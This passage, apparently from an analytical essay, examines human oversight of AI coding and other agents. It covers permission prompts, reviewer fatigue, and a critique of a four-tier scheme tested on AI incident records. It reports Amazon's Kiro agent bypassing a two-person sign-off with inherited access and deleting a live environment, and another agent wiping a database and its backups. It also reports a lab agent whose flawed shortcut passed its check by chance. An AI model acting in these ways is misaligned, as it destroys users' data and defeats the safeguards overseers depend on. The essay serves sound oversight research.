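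A programmer may still be able to undo the damage. Among the harmful cases whose reversibility Zhong and colleagues could determine, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial work and 40% involved permanent loss. Mild cases are less likely to be reported publicly, so permanent loss probably makes up a smaller share of harmful cases in everyday use. Letting an agent act unless the programmer interrupts it, instead of requiring approval first, is reasonable for edits that can be reversed from the project's saved history, but it reduces oversight of actions such as deleting shared data or exposing secrets.

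The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who answer every permission prompt can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Without knowing how often experienced and less experienced users refused requests, we can't tell whether experienced users stop the agent more often overall. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who grant more autonomy compensate with other safeguards, and found none.

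### Fewer and better prompts

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it, so badly designed prompts are only part of the problem. People who approve routine actions all day pay less attention, and those who stop writing code gradually lose the skill to judge it. Developers may make this worse by training models on users' approvals, because tired reviewers reward whatever is easiest to approve.

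The testers' declining refusal rate fits the claim about attention. The claim about lasting skill loss has less support, because much of the evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working.

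*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, reaches similar conclusions based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory. It lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, observing what it does, controlling it and intervening in time. Passi and Singh argue that developers concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

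In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed, then average those results across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. By chance that fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. A reviewer could have approved each command and checked the final number without noticing the error. The researchers found it only when they reconstructed the agent's method.

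Showing people everything an agent does doesn't solve the problem either. In another example from the report, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. That is far more than anyone would read to check such an answer.

Both papers recommend interrupting people less often but at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits in advance on what the agent may do alone, and letting it finish a unit of work before a human reviews all the changes together. Anthropic's usage data give this some support, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a question about a plan is still far more likely to change what the agent does. A plan wouldn't reveal the malicious package, so users who approve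 plans still need a sandbox or a prompt about sensitive files.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. A check for ambiguity would have caught the instruction "clean up old branches" before the agent wrote any command.

With fewer prompts, more depends on whoever decides which actions need one, because users never learn which prompts were left out. An organisation can at least measure how well its people answer the remaining ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses an error could then take a break or be retrained. They warn that employers could also use these records to judge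 their staff.

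## Testing allocation schemes against incident records

Planted errors measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes, but not whether an organisation sends her the right decisions. To check that, researchers can apply a scheme for dividing decisions between people and machines to past incidents and count how many it would have prevented. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, did this with 177 incidents and concluded that the scheme would probably have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of 41 harmful events. That figure is unreliable, and several of the reasons would affect any study based on incident records.

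### Four tiers and 177 incidents

Bahidika sorts AI agents' actions by their stakes (how much harm a mistake could do) and reversibility (how easily someone could undo it).

| Tier | Actions | What humans do | Example from finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Automatic | Low stakes, reversible | Nothing at the time; the system keeps a log | Reading an account balance |
| 2: Notify | Medium stakes | Receive a notification at once and may revoke the action | Paying a scheduled bill |
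| 3: Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | Approve the action before it happens | A transfer above a set amount |
| 4: Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Several people authorise the action, or nobody may | Signing a contract with another company |

Tier 3 is an approval rule. Tier 2 is a veto rule if the agent waits before acting; otherwise, it only gives users a right to undo the action. Bahidika wants users to have a "sufficient window" for revoking an action but doesn't specify how long it should be.

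The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone. A copy from April 2026 contained 1,449 incidents, the earliest from 1983. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so this sample largely predates today's coding agents. Bahidika found 214 incidents with agreed codes, of which 177 had clear entries for both autonomy and harm.

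A rubric then turned the two codes into a tier. The table shows the tier and the number of incidents for each combination, with Bahidika's labels.

| Autonomy | Negligible: no tangible harm | Minor: harm possible in future | Moderate: near miss | Severe: harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 1: 78 | Tier 1: 2 | Tier 2: 3 | Tier 4: 15 |
| Medium | Tier 1: 10 | Tier 2: 3 | Tier 3: 3 | Tier 4: 11 |
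| High | Tier 1: 31 | Tier 2: 3 | Tier 3: 3 | Tier 4: 15 |

This puts 121 incidents in tier 1, nine in tier 2, six in tier 3 and 41 in tier 4.

CSET's annotators had coded some incidents independently, so Bahidika could check how often their codes led to the same tier. Bahidika measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of incidents on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement. The three pairs of annotators scored 0.58, 0.75 and 0.77, although the 0.75 is based on only eight incidents. If annotators used the tiers in the same proportions as the whole sample, they would agree on 52% of incidents by chance, and scores of 0.58 and 0.77 would mean that they agreed on about 80% and 89%.

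### When the outcome decides the tier

The rubric puts every incident with no tangible harm in tier 1 and every incident with actual harm in tier 4. The harm code alone therefore determines the tier for 160 of the 177 incidents, but nobody knows the harm before the system acts. Suppose a bank's agent pays two scheduled bills in the same way, and one payment goes to the wrong account. The rubric would put the correct payment in tier 1 and the misdirected one in tier 4. A designer choosing a rule beforehand can't tell them apart, and Bahidika's own examples put both in tier 2.

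This also limits what the kappa scores can show. Two annotators who agree that harm occurred will almost always choose the same tier, whether or not they would agree on how much oversight the action needed.

To estimate how many harmful events the scheme would have prevented, Bahidika put the 26 events with medium or high autonomy in tier 4 and the 15 with low autonomy in tier 2, where a human would have received a notification. But the rubric puts all 41 in tier 4. Applied consistently, it would have forbidden each action or required several people to authorise it. The rubric would get the same perfect score on any set of incidents, because it restricts whatever turned out to cause harm.

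The rubric also uses autonomy instead of reversibility, one of the two factors meant to determine the tier. The coding guide, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, has no field for reversibility. Autonomy describes the oversight a system already had, and oversight is what the scheme is meant to recommend.

The word "severe" is also misleading. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* explains that the levels describe how close an incident came to harm, and leaves severity to future work. In its example, a self-driving car runs a red light. It is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and a "harm issue" if the junction is empty. Scraped skin counts as a harm event, so Bahidika's severe category can include a graze, while a near miss that could have killed several people is only moderate. CSET codes discrimination separately, as an intangible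 harm, so a system that discriminated without injuring anyone or costing them money would be placed in tier 1, where the only human involvement is a periodic audit.

An older CSET coding did grade severity, and under it only five of 72 incidents (7%) fell in tier 4, compared with 23% in the main sample. Bahidika suggests that the share of prohibited cases may grow as AI spreads, but acknowledges that the two codings label harm differently. The difference in labels alone could explain much of the gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades harm more finely, using a language model to rate each incident on 13 types of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Those ratings would distinguish the graze from the death, but they too describe the outcome.

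### A reversed autonomy scale

In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, Autonomy1 means that a system operates with no human oversight at the time, and Autonomy3 means that a human chooses whether to follow the system's suggestion. Bahidika reverses this scale, stating that Autonomy1, Autonomy2 and Autonomy3 stand for low, medium and high autonomy.

If Bahidika applied the codes as stated, the rows for low and high autonomy need to change places. The tier counts then change only slightly, to 122, 8, 6 and 41. The figure of 26 stays the same because there happen to be 15 harmful events at each end of the scale, but it now covers different events. In 15 of the 26, a human had already decided to go ahead, so those events are evidence of failed human review. In the 15 that Bahidika would handle with a notification, nobody was overseeing the system.

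With the labels corrected, the sample looks like this:

| Human's role | Incidents | With actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses whether to proceed | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Watches and can override | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| No oversight at the time | 98 | 15 | 15% |

These figures more likely reflect differences in why each kind of failure reaches the database than any danger that human involvement adds to AI systems.

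### The cases nobody reports

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters between a harmful event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it, and the database has to pick up the report. Sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers is likely to get through, but harm from a credit model that slowly disadvantages certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably isn't. According to CSET, more than 99% of the AI Incident Database's reports were in English as of March 2023.

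These filters could produce the pattern in the table. News outlets may report an absurd mistake by an unsupervised system even if it does no harm, but report a mistake that a human approved only if somebody gets hurt.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method by the economist Charles Manski for calculating how much unreported cases could change a result. Suppose the database has missed as many incidents of each kind as it contains. Among incidents without oversight, the true share that did harm could then be anywhere from 8% (if none of the missing ones did harm) to 58% (if they all did). Among incidents where a human chose whether to proceed, the range is 14% to 64%. The ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the records which arrangement is safer.

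Even a complete record of failures would omit the cases that went well. Suppose the 26 events all involved the same type of action. If agents took that action 1,300 times, 2% of the actions went wrong. Approval then has a lower expected loss than a veto in the cost model, if a wrong action is 100 times as bad as a missed one. If agents took the action 26 million times, only one in a million went wrong, and the veto rule is far better. The incident records would be identical in both situations. The 119 records without tangible harm don't supply the missing cases, because somebody reported each of them as an incident. The 290 reports of file damage by coding agents also omit the actions that went well.

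For the same reason, nobody can count the scheme's false alarms from these records. Counting only the incidents a scheme would have prevented gives a perfect score to one that forbids agents to do anything.

Bahidika acknowledges some of these problems. The study's stated limits are that:

- annotators often disagreed about autonomy, with kappa scores of 0.44 and 0.50 for two of the three pairs
- the same incidents helped to motivate the scheme and then tested it
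- a single harm label covers events of very different size
- the estimate assumes perfect enforcement and ignores costs, false positives and attempts to get around the rules
- one person did the analysis.

Bahidika calls the result "a meaningful empirical anchor, not conclusive validation". "Meaningful empirical anchor" is too generous, since the main figure depends on the outcome code and a reversed scale. The four tiers might still be a good scheme, but these 177 incidents can't show that they are.

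### Studies of what people could do

Some newer studies pay more attention to the people around the system. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database and a second public collection, AIAAIC, and kept 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers independently coded 139 of them and agreed almost perfectly on whether autonomy was low or high (kappa 0.95), probably partly because they had only two levels to choose from.

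They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that qualified. None of the 23 required a new category of failure, so the list of categories looks more complete than the counts.

In 60 of the 695 incidents, people could see a problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. Autonomy was high in 54 of these. This would be expected if agents do more between human checks. However, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of their counts, which depend on what people report. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new systems.

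Their high level covers both agents that wait for the user's approval and agents whose user sees only a summary afterwards. CSET's scale puts these at opposite ends, so the same incident could count as highly autonomous in one study and as human-controlled in the other. The figure of 54 out of 60 therefore can't be used to compare approval with a veto.

One of the cases undermines the assumption of perfect enforcement. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The company normally required two people to sign off on changes to live systems, the kind of safeguard tier 4 calls for. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the sign-off. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A study that only classified the action by tier would count this as a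 disaster that tier 4 prevents.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET report by Hoffmann, sorts incidents from the database into six mechanisms, one of which is a failure of human oversight. This category helps to find relevant cases, but testing an allocation scheme also requires identifying which part of the oversight failed.

### A sounder test, step by step

A better test would have six steps, most of which researchers have already tried in some form.

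1. Fix the scheme before looking at the incidents. It should depend only on things people can observe beforehand, such as the type of action, the amount of money and whether a backup exists. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) applies fixed promises to nine reported incidents and specifies what evidence each promise would need. One promise covers destructive actions without consent. When an agent ran a command that deleted a user's home folder, that promise could have required approval for the exact command, but it couldn't have determined which files the command would delete.

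2. Code each incident only from what people knew before the action. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, a study of 30 incidents with coding agents, described each action and rated what it could have led to before coding the outcome. One agent deleted a branch of a project on a user's computer. Yan rated the potential harm as high because unsaved work could have been lost for good, although a copy on a server limited the actual damage. Yan had already read the full reports, however, and notes that this order reduces hindsight without removing it. A team could do better by having one person write a summary that stops just before the action and giving it to coders who don't know what happened next.

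3. Have several coders fill in the allocation record independently, and measure their agreement on each field. They should enter "unknown" where the sources don't give an answer. Yan did this with gaps, but was the only coder.

4. State which field the scheme would have changed, and whether the human had time to use the change. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A notification with a right to revoke would have been useless unless the deletion waited for it, whereas an approval rule would have held the deletion until somebody answered. Noticing takes time too. None of Yan's 30 reports describes a person noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 the person noticed only after the damage.

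5. Add uneventful cases. Researchers would need a random sample of similar actions from the same period, coded in the same way, to see how many harmless actions the scheme would stop. Public databases don't contain these, so *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends getting audit data from the organisations that run the systems. It also recommends logging failures that somebody caught before they took effect.

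6. Hold some incidents back. The team can use older incidents to improve the scheme and newer ones to test it. Splitting them by date is harder on the scheme than splitting them at random, because agents change quickly, but it is closer to how an organisation would use the results.

An invented example shows how much the fifth step can matter. Suppose agents have taken a million actions, 40 of which did harm, and researchers apply two schemes to those 40 and to a random sample of 10,000 harmless actions.

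| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, out of 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Harmless actions stopped, out of 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Harmless actions stopped, estimated for all million | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions stopped for each harmful one | 667 | 42 |

Scheme A looks better on incident records alone, but if each stopped action takes six minutes to review, it needs about 2,000 hours of work and scheme B about 100. Scheme A's reviewers would also see only one harmful action in nearly 700, which makes them less likely to catch all 30. Scheme A could still be the right choice if the six extra harmful actions it stops would kill people, but whoever decides needs to see both the harm prevented and the review time.

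### The Tornado and a Michigan claim

The 2003 Tornado shooting shows how little evidence an incident record can contain. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 444*, consists of three press articles and a short description. It records that the crew had a minute to decide, but wrongly names the US Air Force instead of the Army as the operator. CSET never coded the incident, so it isn't among the 177. A coder with only this entry could fill in the action and the deadline, but would have to look elsewhere for most of what the crew knew. The British inquiry supplies much of it, and McCarthy's MIT thesis reanalyses the shooting using STAMP, a model used to find the causes of an accident in the whole system around it.

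A coder who knows that the target was a Tornado sees only the danger of firing, while one whose summary stopped just before the launch would also see that holding fire could have killed the crew if the target had been a missile.

Launching a missile is lethal and irreversible, so it belongs in tier 4. A complete ban would leave the battery defenceless, so the remaining option is authorisation by several people. That would change the actor type by adding a second approver, perhaps at battalion headquarters. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay, and the inquiry summary doesn't establish whether an answer could have come within the minute. The result of the fourth step is therefore "unknown". The fifth step also fails, because the Defense Science Board's figures count engagements but omit the occasions when a crew saw such a symbol and rightly held fire.

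Grant Bauserman's unemployment claim in Michigan is easier to test because he sued, so his case has letters and court papers with exact dates. The AI Incident Database's entry on the state's fraud-detection system had 14 reports at last count, including one about a different claimant's letter, but its summaries of them leave out how long people had to reply and what happened if they didn't. CSET never coded this incident either, and might have excluded it, because its definition of AI doesn't cover rule-based software.

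Before it found fraud, the agency had both wage records that conflicted with his claim and a written statement from him denying that he had earned those wages. Almost $20,000 was at stake, but the agency could refund any money it took, so the finding fits tier 3, which would have required an employee to approve it. The decision was not urgent, so the scheme meets the fourth step's time requirement. The employee might still have missed the mistake, since many findings with staff involvement were also wrong.

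Michigan also has something close to a comparison group. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature in continuing efforts* (2017) divides about 50,000 cases into 22,000 that the computer decided alone and 28,000 with some staff involvement. The agency's final figures, six months later, split the cases very differently, so a researcher would first have to find out what the agency counted as a case. Both sets of figures cover only cases the agency had decided, so a researcher couldn't learn from them how many suspicious claims the system examined and correctly left alone.

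### What air accident investigators have to work with

Investigators of the Überlingen collision could establish what each crew heard and did to within a second or two, because the aircraft carried recorders and the ground stations had stored radar data. This let them distinguish what the controller knew from what he could have known. The records also let EUROCONTROL simulate the flight paths to test what would have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. Readers could check the three countries' objections against the same timeline.

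The method has limits even in aviation. A simulation can calculate where an aircraft would have been, but not whether a second controller would have noticed the conflict. A single accident, however well documented, also can't show how often the same arrangement works. Aviation has other sources for that, including a confidential system through which crews and controllers report near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes this reporting system as mature and finds that the equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised.

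Incidents involving AI agents should be easier to reconstruct than those in cockpits, since software can record the time of every step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators, with particular attention to the agent's tool use and written reasoning. Wang and colleagues list what the public databases leave out about the human side: how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. They also list autonomy, which is missing for most incidents, though CSET has coded it for a few hundred.

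To fill in an allocation record, an investigator would also need the exact text and options on the user's screen, when they appeared, when the user answered, if at all, and when the action took effect. Companies would have to keep these details for a random sample of ordinary sessions as well. If they save logs only after something goes wrong, investigators will get better timelines but still won't be able to count false alarms.
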